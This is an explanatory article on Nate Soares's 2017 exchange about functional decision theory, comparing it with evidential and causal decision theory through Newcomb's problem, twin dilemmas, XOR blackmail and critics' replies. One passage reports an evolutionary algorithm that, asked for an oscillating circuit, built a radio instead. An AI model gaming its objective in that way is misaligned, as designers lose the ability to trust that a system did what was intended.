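# "Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent": Nate Soares on functional decision theory

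## The 2017 exchange and the three decision theories it compares

*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* is an edited email exchange between Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and an anonymous acquaintance who argues from the standpoint of mainstream game theory. They discuss decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published the exchange on its blog on 7 April 2017, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI linked it on the discussion site LessWrong two days later.

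The emails discuss *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that Soares had just written with the philosopher Ben Levinstein. It proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a replacement for the two leading accounts of rational choice, and they presented it at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle in May 2017. The acquaintance liked the paper but doubted that some of its problems made sense. The post consists of excerpts from those emails, each with a reply from Soares. MIRI warns in the introduction that some of his positions are stronger than FDT needs. For example, someone could accept FDT but reject his boldest remark, that all decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions.

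### Three rules for choosing

The two older theories are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). An EDT agent takes the action she would most like to learn she had taken. A CDT agent takes the action with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever her action does not cause. An FDT agent treats her choice as the output of a decision algorithm and picks the output with the best results across everything that depends on that output, including other copies or models of the same algorithm.

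All three agents maximise expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. They differ in the probabilities they use. Soares and Levinstein write s for a state of the world, a for an action, o[a, s] for the outcome of the two together and u for its utility. With each sum running over all the states s, the formulas are:

EDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(o[a, s])

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) · u(o[a, s])

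FDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P,G) = a)) · u(o[a, s])

P(s | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of s, given that the agent does a. It reflects every correlation between act and world, whatever its source.

The "do" operation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It needs a graph, G, whose arrows run from causes to effects. To work out do(Act = a), the agent sets the variable Act to a, follows the arrows out of it, recalculates every variable they reach, and leaves the others at their old probabilities. This cuts the link between the act and its own causes. For example, a falling barometer is evidence of rain, but "do" describes pushing the needle down by hand, which has no effect on the weather.

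FDT applies the same operation to a different variable. Soares and Levinstein's slogan for this is "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." In the agent's model of the world, the variable FDT(P,G) represents the output of her decision procedure when it runs on her beliefs P and her graph G. The graph now needs arrows for logical connections as well as causal ones. Setting the variable to a changes her act and anything else that depends on the same computation.

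They call this wider connection subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, a longer paper on the same theory, explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who reads 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows the same, though no signal passes between them, because both displays depend on the same function. The calculators don't need a shared history, since calculators from two civilisations that had never met would also agree. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. A scribe in Paris who copies down the calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different. Coincidental similarities don't count as subjunctive dependence. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris wouldn't change the colour of the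 one in Tokyo.

The dependence can also be partial, because a faulty calculator, or a predictor with a rough model of the agent, matches the function only most of the time. One difficulty is that a function's output on a given input could not have been different, and nobody has a general theory of how to suppose that it was.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box, A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. The predictor has since left, and the contents of the boxes will not change.

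For an EDT agent, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there. The expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the expected value of taking both is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box.

A CDT agent reasons that her choice has no causal effect on the contents of B, so she uses the same probability p that B is full for both options. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both. A good predictor will usually have predicted this and left B empty, so she usually leaves with $1,000.

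The FDT agent gets the same figures as the EDT agent, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, but by CDT's kind of reasoning. The predictor must have used an accurate model of how she decides. If her procedure were to output "one box", that model would very probably have output "one box" too, and B would be full. The prediction was made in the past, but it depends on the same function as her act, so she treats it as varying with her choice.

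EDT and FDT agree here, so Yudkowsky and Soares use another problem, the smoking lesion, to distinguish them. It is set in a fictional world where smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and survival at $1,000,000. The textbook EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The CDT and FDT agents smoke, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning and the chance of cancer is the same either way. Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which holds that an agent who already feels the craving learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking. Soares and Levinstein therefore base their case against EDT on XOR blackmail, where they think the defence fails.

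Causal decision theorists know that one-boxers end up richer. They usually answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and that an agent should not be blamed for meeting such a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that unfair problems exist. For example, a predictor could enrich only those agents who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet *because* it comes first. But they point out that Newcomb's predictor pays for a predicted act, however the agent arrives at it. This rebuts the charge that the problem simply favours one theory by name, but it doesn't answer the causal theorist's main point, that the money is already either in the box or not when the agent chooses. The two sides also dispute whether average winnings are the right measure of a rational act.

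### Twins, and the quarrel with game theory

The same conflict appears with two agents and no predictor. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms. Each must cooperate or defect, knowing that the other reasons exactly as she does. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

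The CDT agent reasons as she does in Newcomb's problem. Whatever the chance that her twin cooperates, defecting earns her $1,000 more, so she defects, her twin does too, and each gets $1,000. The EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation would be good news about her twin. The FDT agent cooperates because the same procedure determines both choices, and she prefers the result when it outputs "cooperate". She would do so even if she didn't care about her twin's welfare. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) recommends cooperating even when the match is imperfect, with an opponent who makes the same choice 90% of the time. At the payoffs above, the expected value of cooperating would be $900,000, compared with $101,000 for defecting.

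The first disagreement in the exchange that MIRI published centres on this dilemma. The correspondent suspects that game theorists would get these problems right if somebody stated them in enough detail. On this view, people have lacked a way to write down a problem that contains a very good predictor, but their decision theories aren't wrong. FDT supplies a way by showing where to intervene, and standard methods can then solve the problem. At the least, the correspondent would like MIRI to say that CDT does not represent mainstream Bayesian game theory and is only one possible response to cases that game theorists do not normally consider.

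Soares disagrees. He writes that once the world contains accurate predictors, its future can depend on the behaviour of the algorithm they are predicting, and that an algorithm that accounts for logical as well as causal structure will do better there. He gives the one-shot prisoner's dilemma as a case where the difference is more than notation. In game theory, defection is rational in that dilemma, but two FDT agents who know what they are facing will cooperate.

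He traces the gap to an assumption game theorists call common knowledge of rationality, which means that every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that the others know it, and so on. He argues that "rational" here means "uses CDT". If it means "uses FDT" instead, the same style of analysis yields cooperation.

Soares seems right that the assumption is not neutral. A textbook player holds the other players' strategies fixed and looks for the best response to them, as CDT does. But the correspondent also has a point, because a payoff table does not include the fact that both players run the same procedure. A game theorist could say that adding this fact changes the game, since two of the four cells become unreachable and anyone would then choose the better of the remaining two. Soares can reply that game theory already lets players know how their opponents reason,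 and that he is only taking that knowledge seriously. This is a strong answer for exact twins, but if two people merely think alike, someone has to say how much likeness is enough, and Soares concedes that researchers can handle these dependencies only in "many simple cases".

Near the end of the exchange, Soares describes a formal bridge between the two fields. MIRI had studied agents that model one another as computer programs, using an idealised device called a reflective oracle to let them predict each other without getting stuck in an endless loop. Such agents can reach stable beliefs about each other, and in ordinary games those stable points are the Nash equilibria, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. But these agents use CDT, partly because nobody has a general algorithm for the suppositions that FDT requires. The mathematics therefore recovers classical game theory,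 but not yet the cooperative version Soares prefers.

### The exchange in MIRI's research

By 2017 MIRI had been working towards FDT for about eight years. MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced the Damascus paper, describes FDT as the successor to timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky first discussed in 2009 and wrote up in 2010, and as a generalisation of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A timeless agent conditions on what she observes before choosing, which MIRI now considers a mistake. An updateless agent instead chooses a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and judges it from the standpoint she had before observing anything. Soares and Fallenstein drew two ideas from Dai's proposal in 2015. The first is to choose among whole policies. The second is to consider what would happen if an algorithm's output were different,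 where CDT considers what would happen if a physical act were different.

The new name was partly a matter of presentation. Rob Bensinger (2021), in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, explains that "UDT" had come to cover too many different proposals and seemed unlikely to catch on. Soares recalls that Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper partly because he did not share its emphasis on causal-style graphs. Even people at MIRI disagreed about what FDT covers. In the same conversation, Abram Demski takes it to include theories that update on observations, while Bensinger thinks it was never meant to. Scott Garrabrant thinks the central idea of FDT is to identify with one's algorithm rather than one's body.

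*The Journal of Philosophy* accepted a revision of the shorter paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in November 2019 and printed it in May 2020 (Levinstein and Soares 2020). Its abstract is a little milder than the workshop version's and no longer describes the counterexamples to EDT and CDT as "fatal".

The institute spent years on puzzles about boxes and twins because it was worried about AI. Soares and Fallenstein argued that tests cannot show that a very capable system will choose well in situations its designers never imagined. They cited an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, meant to produce an oscillating circuit, instead turned the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Designers therefore need to understand why a decision procedure works, which begins with being able to state what a best decision is.

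They also thought designers could not leave the question to the machine. Suppose a CDT agent expects to be copied and then to play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. It would rewrite itself to cooperate if it could do so before the copying, because the copy would inherit the change. If it got the chance only afterward, it would refuse, because it would regard the copy's choice as independent of its own.

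Bensinger describes a different motive in *Comment on decision theory*. He writes that puzzles about counterfactuals and coordination pointed to gaps in the best available account of good reasoning, and that MIRI wanted to fill those gaps, not to make sure that future AI systems would be "decision-theoretic". The 2015 paper is closer to engineering, since it discusses the decision procedures that powerful systems should use. But it treats the ideal procedure as a standard for judging practical methods, and Soares and Fallenstein say that no machine could run it.

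MIRI has since moved away from the "Agent Foundations" programme, to which this work belonged. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI says that its focus on the programme began in 2013 and that a more engineering-heavy line of research became the main effort from 2017 to 2020. MIRI (2024) reports in its end-of-year update that it began scaling back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards communications and governance in 2023. By March 2026, when Longterm Wiki saved a copy of the institute's research page, the stated focus was trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI models. According to a comment under the June newsletter from MIRI (2024), a new network for agent foundations applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI members and got only relatively small amounts.

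## How a decision rule can make an outcome impossible

The correspondent suspected that many problems with perfect predictors contradict themselves. If so, such problems cannot arise, and it doesn't matter what CDT would recommend in them. In the exchange that MIRI published, Soares grants that these problems contain contradictory branches but replies that every decision problem does. On his view, decisions affect the world by making some outcomes contradictory.

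### Why a worse choice would be a contradiction

Soares has in mind an agent that is a deterministic program, so the same input always produces the same output. The program models what would follow from each available action, ranks the actions by their results and outputs the highest-ranked one. Suppose the agent can pick up either $1 or $100 and values only money. It ranks "take $100" above "take $1". If it output "take $1" anyway, then "take $1" would have to rank highest, because the program by definition outputs the highest-ranked action. But "take $1" doesn't rank highest, so the program cannot output it while working as written.

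Somebody who knew the whole code and the whole state of the world could therefore rule out every action but one in advance. The program still has to model the actions it won't take, because it finds the best action by comparing them all. Soares therefore doesn't consider it a flaw for an algorithm to reason about impossible situations. He concludes that "all decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions", and that people write such programs so that a worse output would be contradictory. He says ordinary software works the same way. The author of a tax program writes the code so that the only pattern of current through the transistors consistent with it is the one that completes the tax return.

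So far this is mostly a redescription. A program that always picked the worst action would make good outcomes contradictory in the same sense, so the thesis alone can't show that one decision theory is better than another. The thesis also assumes that nothing goes wrong, but real hardware fails, and a program that draws random numbers has several possible outputs. This may be why Soares says elsewhere that the point of running a decision theory is to make bad futures impossible "or at least very unlikely". His more interesting claim is that an algorithm's design limits which *situations* anyone can put it in.

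### One dollar or a hundred

Soares illustrates this with an agent who can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of striking her brain and making her do the opposite of what she normally would. If she learns that this has happened, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital visit. Soares adds the odd stipulation that she knows she takes the $100 if and only if the ray strikes.

An EDT agent asks what each action would reveal. Taking the $100 would mean the ray had struck, and taking the $1 would mean it hadn't.

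EDT: U($100) = 100 − 1,000 = −900 and U($1) = 1

She takes the $1, which costs her $99, except on the rare occasions when the ray strikes and flips her choice to the $100. Her belief about herself is therefore true, and the problem statement (the list of facts the problem stipulates) is consistent. Soares calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

A CDT agent treats the ray as something her act cannot influence, so its probability, ε, is the same for both options.

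CDT: U($100) = 100 − 1,000ε and U($1) = 1 − 1,000ε

Taking the $100 is better by $99 whatever ε is. An FDT agent supposes a different output for her algorithm, which the ray then reverses with probability ε, so the figures change slightly but her choice stays the same.

FDT: U($100) = 100 − 1,099ε and U($1) = 1 − 901ε

CDT and FDT agents both take the $100 nearly every time, with no ray involved, so it is false that they take it only when a ray strikes, and nobody can truthfully describe them as being in this problem. Soares concludes that whether a problem statement is consistent depends on which algorithm the agent runs. Telling an EDT agent a "fact" about herself can steer her into a bad outcome, but the same trick fails on CDT and FDT agents. He counts it in a decision theory's favor when running it makes some descriptions of low-utility situations inconsistent. The example gives FDT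 no advantage over CDT, however, because it has no predictor and the two theories agree.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a different kind of contradiction in a problem called Murder Lesion. An agent is aiming a gun at a despot, and knows that 20% of people have a brain lesion that makes them more likely to shoot but certain to miss. Soares and Levinstein point out that drawing her graph with an arrow from the lesion to the output of FDT contradicts the problem statement, because FDT is a fixed function and a lesion cannot change its output on given inputs. The lesion has to affect the act in another way, such as by giving some people a different algorithm. In the version they work out, the FDT agent shoots. A hit is worth 10 and a miss −30, so a shot that her algorithm controls has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. They accept that agents who shoot may do worse on average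 than agents who don't, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. The contradiction here shows that the graph is wrong but doesn't save the agent from anything, so it supports the thesis less than the cosmic ray example does.

### How much this counts against EDT

Yudkowsky and Soares include the cosmic ray to answer a standard defence of EDT. In a simpler version of the problem without the ray, an EDT agent is certain that she will take the $1. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she then cannot evaluate taking the $100, because she would have to condition on something to which she gives probability zero. Defenders of EDT reply that nobody should be that certain, since a stray cosmic ray might make her take the other option. With the ray included, both actions have a positive probability and both conditional values exist, yet the agent still takes the $1.

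The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks they describe EDT wrongly. His blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* includes part of his referee report on their paper, which a philosophy journal rejected. He objects to their claim that an EDT agent who is certain of an act must perform it. As far as he can tell, the claim needs two assumptions: that an act with probability zero has no expected utility, and that any defined expected utility beats an undefined one. Many people have argued against the first, he says, and he sees no reason to believe the second. His objection is fair for the simpler version, but it doesn't apply to the cosmic ray case, where nothing has probability zero.

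A better defence is to ask how the agent came to hold her belief. Suppose she gives some probability c to deliberately taking the $100. Once c is more than about nine times ε, a ray would be involved in fewer than one in ten of the cases where she takes the $100, and EDT recommends taking it. If the chance of a ray is one in a billion, c need only be ten in a billion. An EDT agent who expects to take the $100 does take it, so this belief is self-fulfilling too. The problem therefore works only against an agent who is already almost certain that she will leave $99 behind, and Soares stipulates that she is.

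Schwarz similarly writes that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who defend EDT, have argued convincingly that medical cases such as the smoking lesion would have to be highly unusual. Soares could answer that an unusual problem can still expose a flaw, and that anyone who can talk an agent into such a belief can exploit her. But part of the fault would then lie in how she forms beliefs about herself, which a decision rule isn't supposed to settle.

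Abram Demski thinks the essay's title can even support EDT in the smoking lesion problem, where the textbook EDT agent abstains from smoking. The problem assumes a population in which smokers tend to have the lesion. Demski has the impression that some philosophers blame EDT for its advice even if a population of EDT agents could never produce those statistics. He reads the title as an objection to this, and credits EDT with making the situation impossible. He has found a way to get EDT agents into a smoking lesion problem, but it requires special assumptions about their internal design, and he thinks one could blame that design instead of EDT.

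Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. They write that if an EDT agent lives among other EDT agents, none of them smoke, and there should be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. The problem works only if the agent has false beliefs, and they recommend that philosophers abandon it. So Soares's standard, applied evenly, counts against EDT in the cosmic ray problem but for it in the smoking lesion.

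### Leong and Demski on "making" something inconsistent

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, a post on how to reason about choices an agent will not make, Chris_Leong (2019) argued that some decision problems are trivial. If the facts leave only one action possible, the answer to what the agent should do is just "The only action consistent with the problem statement". In the comments, Demski asked him what he thought of the motto that decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent.

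Leong agreed that decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent, but only in a sense that made the claim trivially true. He found it strange to speak of making an outcome inconsistent when it already was. Once the agent and the world are fully defined, the agent will only ever take one action. Every other action contradicts that definition, and it isn't clear which of them she "could have chosen" and which were never possible.

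He added that any situation a person is really in is consistent, so it is only an analogy to say that the person makes it inconsistent. He preferred to talk about a program and an input that represents the situation. A programmer can write the program so that its output for that input guarantees that the program is never actually in that situation.

Demski replied with a dinner. A predictor cooks you a meal, chosen from among the meals that it predicts you will eat. Suppose that it puts a pudding you dislike in front of you. You know how the cook chooses, so you know that you are going to eat the pudding. Demski says that you should refuse it all the same. A person who would refuse pudding never finds it on the table, whereas someone who reasons "I am bound to eat this" and gives in will get pudding. What you would do in a situation that cannot occur therefore affects what you get to eat.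 (The case is incomplete, he notes, until somebody says what the cook does if there is nothing you would eat.)

Demski said that Leong's account of programs and inputs was almost exactly his own view, but he objected to the word "analogically" because some algorithms literally would not eat the pudding. He was also wary of the notion of an input, because the accurate prediction might come from the agent's own reasoning rather than from outside her.

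Leong seems right about the verb, since nothing changes from possible to impossible when an agent decides. But Demski's argument doesn't require such a change. The agent's code already determines what the agent would do if the pudding arrived, and the cook acts on that.

They still disagreed about how to tell which actions are open to an agent. Chris_Leong proposed erasing some information from the problem, such as what the agent will decide, until several consistent possibilities remain, and then comparing them. Demski thought there were too many ways of choosing what to erase for this to help much. He would instead look at the program itself, which considers each output from a given set. Leong objected that some agents take shortcuts and never consider every action, and that an outside judge should be able to fault an agent for overlooking one. By the end, Demski thought they differed mainly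 over what to investigate first.

### Which agents do better

If a decision can keep an agent out of a situation, it matters whether we credit the agent's decision theory for avoiding it. In a footnote to the exchange that MIRI published, Soares responds to the complaint that problems with predictors are unfair to CDT, citing David Lewis's essay "Why Ain'cha Rich?" as an example. A predictor could give $1,000,000 to anyone who uses FDT, but another could do the same for CDT or EDT, so such cases don't help us choose between the theories. He argues that Newcomb's problem is different because it rewards agents for their acts, and a decision theory's job is to choose acts. If it were unfair to criticise CDT for choosing badly there, nobody could fairly criticise any agent for any choice, because every agent could say that its decision theory made it choose that way.

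Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They know of no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they admit that the definition needs work. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does. An FDT agent always loses this game, while CDT and EDT agents might win it. The outcome depends only on how the agent acts, yet the game seems unfair to the FDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to compare her score with a CDT agent's score in a game where players must act differently from a CDT agent, but they have no general method for finding the matching game.

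Schwarz finds the definition loaded because it doesn't say what kind of dependence counts. If evidential dependence counts, EDT will often beat FDT. A causal theorist will say Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since the payout also depends on what is in the box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents earn more over the long run in many fair problems, but he calls that reading "tailored to FDT".

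Schwarz would count only the outcomes that are possible once the agent faces the problem. Suppose a blackmailer could ruin you and wants a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. FDT can recommend refusing, because a good predictor seldom blackmails people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since the threat has already arrived. In October 2022, a commenter named James objected that FDT would recommend paying a small enough demand if the blackmailer sometimes made mistakes. For example, if ruin would cost $100,000 and the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, FDT recommends refusing the $1 demand only if he threatens refusers less than once in 100,000 times. Schwarz accepted that the answer depends on the error rate, but his example only requires a blackmailer who threatens refusers rarely enough for FDT to recommend refusing.

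In January 2019, a commenter called artifax brought Soares's thesis into this dispute by quoting it under Schwarz's post. Artifax argued that a perfect blackmailer never threatens an FDT agent, so the case in which she refuses and is ruined is logically impossible and shouldn't count against her. If the blackmailer is imperfect, the case is possible but rare, and in artifax's view FDT still does better. The one exception was an environment that punishes agents for using FDT, a problem artifax thought no decision theory could solve.

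Schwarz replied two days later that he had meant fallible predictors all along, so nothing in his cases was impossible. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he thought it somewhat better to try the theories on many different problems and compare how their followers fare, "no matter how these problems came about". Selfish CDT agents usually do better on that test. He said he couldn't prove his test was the better one, and it's hard to see how either side could. If predictors are fallible, the appeal to contradiction can't decide between the theories, so the choice depends on whether we judge an agent from before the problem arises or from inside it.

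Schwarz also describes a case, Procreation, where he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT does better. A man is deciding whether to have a child, and he knows that having one would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. According to Schwarz, FDT therefore tells him to have the child. A CDT agent stays childless and has a much better life.

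Several commenters thought the case was incoherent. Artifax argued that the father needs the same reason to have had a child, as does the grandfather, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason and would have stayed childless. James argued that the father's own existence did not depend on his choice in the way the son's does, so the father would have chosen not to have a child and the son could not exist. Schwarz answered that the man only needs *reason to believe* that his father faced the same choice. His reply avoids outright contradiction. In a family where every member holds this belief and only the founder is mistaken, they all have children and are miserable, but every descendant owes his existence, which he values, to the rule that made his ancestors have children. Whether FDT has served them badly depends on whether we count their existence among its results or take it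 as given. Another commenter similarly complained in 2022 that the two agents face different problems, because the CDT agent is choosing between a good life and a bad one, and the FDT agent between a bad life and none.

Schwarz does not think that success in a world like ours requires FDT. He would build a CDT agent who cares about other people, or a vengeful one who would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer. Such agents cooperate with their twins and deter blackmailers because they have different desires, not a different decision theory. James objected that this blurs the line between goals and strategies. He would treat each thought experiment like a unit test, a small automatic check that programmers run on their code. The test would take a strategy as input and return a score, and the correct decision theory would get the top score every time. Schwarz replied that somebody still has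 to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in his post.

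## Choosing how to act in situations that a predictor imagines

Soares's thesis about contradictions matters most when somebody decides how to treat an agent by predicting what she would do. In the exchange MIRI published, he and his correspondent argue about this using XOR blackmail, the problem on which the Damascus paper bases its argument against EDT. In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two".

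### The termite letter

An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and works out what she would do if she received a letter from him asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. He tells her this in the letter. Should she pay when she receives it?

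An agent may or may not receive the letter, and may or may not have termites. If the predictor is perfect, only two of these four combinations are possible for any given agent.

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

Soares says the agent chooses which row is consistent and which is contradictory. She has no control over the columns. If the chance of termites is 50%, an agent who would pay loses $500,500 on average, and an agent who would refuse loses $500,000. The payer loses $500 more, and the only benefit is that the letter comes when the house is sound instead of when it is infested.

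The difference is far larger in the version Soares and Fallenstein published first. There the agent is an AI system that trades shares, the bad news is a scandal with a 0.4% chance of costing it $150 million, and the letter's sender asks for $100 million. A system that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, while one that would refuse loses $0.6 million.

An EDT agent pays anyway, because once she has the letter, paying would mean she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing would mean she has them and loses $1,000,000. CDT and FDT agents refuse.

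The correspondent finds this fishy. Never paying is the best plan at the outset, but someone who already has the letter seems able to change whether she has termites, because paying is consistent only with a termite-free house. The correspondent wonders whether the trouble comes from assuming a perfect predictor. Soares answers that paying never affects the termites, so it is "basically just burning $1000" whatever the agent has learned. He adds that the problem still works if the predictor is 99% accurate, and probably even if it is 51% accurate, provided termites cost enough more than the payment.

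His claim holds if termites were likely enough to begin with. Suppose the predictor is right 51% of the time and the chance of termites is 50%. An EDT agent who receives the letter expects to lose $491,000 if she pays (a 49% chance of termites, plus the $1,000) and $510,000 if she refuses, so she pays. If the chance of termites was only 1%, paying lowers her expected loss from them by about $800, which is less than the $1,000 payment, so she refuses.

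### Why the agent ignores the letter

FDT's defenders give two arguments for refusing. Soares and Levinstein argue from dominance, meaning that refusing is better whether or not there are termites. They write that with termites, a payer loses $1,001,000 and a refuser loses $1,000,000, and that without termites, a payer loses $1,000 and a refuser loses nothing. The $1,001,000 figure doesn't quite fit FDT. If the agent's algorithm output "pay" and she had termites, a perfect predictor would never have sent the letter, so she would lose only the $1,000,000. Refusing is still better overall, but only because it saves $1,000 when there are no termites.

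Soares makes this correction in the exchange without comment. His agent's choice is updateless, meaning that she doesn't reason "given that I have received the letter". She considers all the worlds she might have been in, including those where no letter comes, and compares the two rows of the table.

An evidentialist can do the same. Before any letter arrives, learning that she would pay would give her no evidence about termites, so she would compare −$500,500 for paying with −$500,000 for refusing and decide to refuse. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Scott Garrabrant gives XOR blackmail as a case where EDT and CDT differ if both update on what they see. He thinks it is hard to make them differ if neither updates. This weakens the Damascus paper's claim that the problem is fatal to EDT. The EDT agent pays because she both treats her act as evidence and updates on the letter,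 and she would refuse if she stopped doing either.

Soares explains why it makes sense to ignore a letter one is holding by starting with the predictor, who has to decide whether to send it. The predictor imagines the agent holding the letter in a house without termites and asks what she would do. If she would refuse, the scene is inconsistent, because the letter would be false, but he has to imagine the scene to find that out. He can then send the letter only if she has termites. Her behaviour in the imagined scene therefore determines what he can do, even though the scene never happens.

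Soares concludes that an agent who wants a hypothetical scene to be contradictory has to be the sort of person who would make it contradictory if she were in it. In his words, forcing the contradiction "never works, but it always would've worked". It never works because someone who is really holding the letter can't make her termites vanish by refusing, but it would have worked in the scene the predictor imagined, on which his forecast depends. Levinstein compares this to backward induction, in which game theorists solve a game starting from its last move, so they have to ask what players would do at points that rational players never reach.

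Soares also suggests that the agent should think of herself as not yet knowing whether her universe is contradictory. Soares and Fallenstein similarly describe an agent who acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was seeing a real threat or was part of the blackmailer's forecast. This framing is vivid, but the argument doesn't need it, because an agent who is certain she is real can still see that the forecast depended on how she responds to letters.

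### Two full boxes

The same reasoning gives a stranger result when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if he predicts that the agent will take only B if she sees both boxes full. She sees the million in B and $1,000 in A.

Under CDT, she should take both boxes, since she will then have $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. The same is now true under EDT, because she can already see the million, and leaving the $1,000 would give her no further evidence that it is there. Under FDT, she should leave the $1,000. With a 99% accurate predictor, the policies of leaving and taking the $1,000 are worth about as much as one-boxing and two-boxing, respectively, in the original problem. CDT and EDT agents seldom face the choice with the million in view, because they usually find B empty.

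Here the agent has to avoid a choice that contradicts what it sees. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who would take both boxes when they are full will never see them full, and so won't get the million. Soares writes that he cares more about being the kind of agent who sees two full boxes than about whether each decision feels intuitive when he makes it.

Abram Demski says this problem is very confusing for anyone who thinks only about actions. The predictor responds to the agent's policy, which is what she would do if she saw a full box. People who miss this can easily conclude that the problem isn't well defined. He thinks it was once common on LessWrong to get the original Newcomb's problem right and still be confused by this one.

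### "Do whatever is best for you" from here on

The correspondent accepts that FDT is the best rule to have beforehand. But suppose an agent cares about her own life from now on, and not about how other instances of her algorithm fare. The correspondent says that once she knows her situation, she should do whatever is best given what she knows, as CDT advises.

Soares first replies that anyone who can make binding commitments should commit now to following FDT in every problem that begins in the future. A CDT agent should agree, because a commitment made today can cause later predictors to treat her better. Soares says he has made this commitment and a stronger one that also covers problems that began in his past.

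He defends the stronger commitment with a case called retrocausal blackmail, which he and Fallenstein devised. A researcher has copied the original source code of a wealthy AI system. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he copies the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the system can rewrite itself so that it can never pay.

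It seems obvious that the system should rewrite itself to refuse to pay. The researcher could work out from the old code that it would do this, and so he would not release the virus. But a CDT system reasons that the researcher is studying a copy, and that nothing it does now can affect the copy. If the researcher concludes from the copy that the system will pay, he will release the virus whatever the system does now, and it is better to lose $100 million than $150 million. So the system doesn't rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that if the system were sure the copy would decline the change, it would pay $49 million to stop anybody from making the change for it.

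This case also shows why FDT has to do more than choose a policy. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of CDT that picks the policy with the best causal effects before observing anything. A system using this version refuses ordinary blackmail, where its policy can influence the blackmailer, but still pays the retrocausal blackmailer, because he took the code too early for its policy to have any causal influence on him. To refuse, the system has to treat the copy's choice and its own as the output of one algorithm.

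Soares admits that none of this would persuade a true CDT agent, because CDT is internally consistent. He is appealing to people who haven't settled on a theory and who find the $100 million payment absurd. That is a reasonable way to argue, but his opponents can also appeal to what people find absurd.

His last example is a New Year's resolution to diet. The dieter would like to break it today and have her future selves keep it. But they reason much as she does, so if she won't give up some comfort today, they probably won't tomorrow. Soares treats this as a twin prisoner's dilemma spread over time. On his account, CDT agents give up because they see no way to bind their later selves, while FDT agents keep the resolution today and expect to go on keeping it. He thinks evolution gave people an ability to do what they promised, and that philosophers were wrong to call using it irrational.

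The example makes FDT's advice feel familiar, but it is weak evidence against CDT. A dieter's choice today also has a causal effect on her choices tomorrow, through habit and her memory of having kept or broken her word. A CDT agent can take those effects into account, so she may have good reason to keep her resolution too.

### A dollar for silence and a bomb in the box

Critics look for cases where following the best policy leads to an obvious loss. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a blackmailer who wants only $1 for his silence. Schwarz adds that you are certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing can't help you by building a reputation. His reply to the defence that refusers seldom get blackmailed is that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He finds it odd to judge a refusal by scenarios in which there is no threat to refuse.

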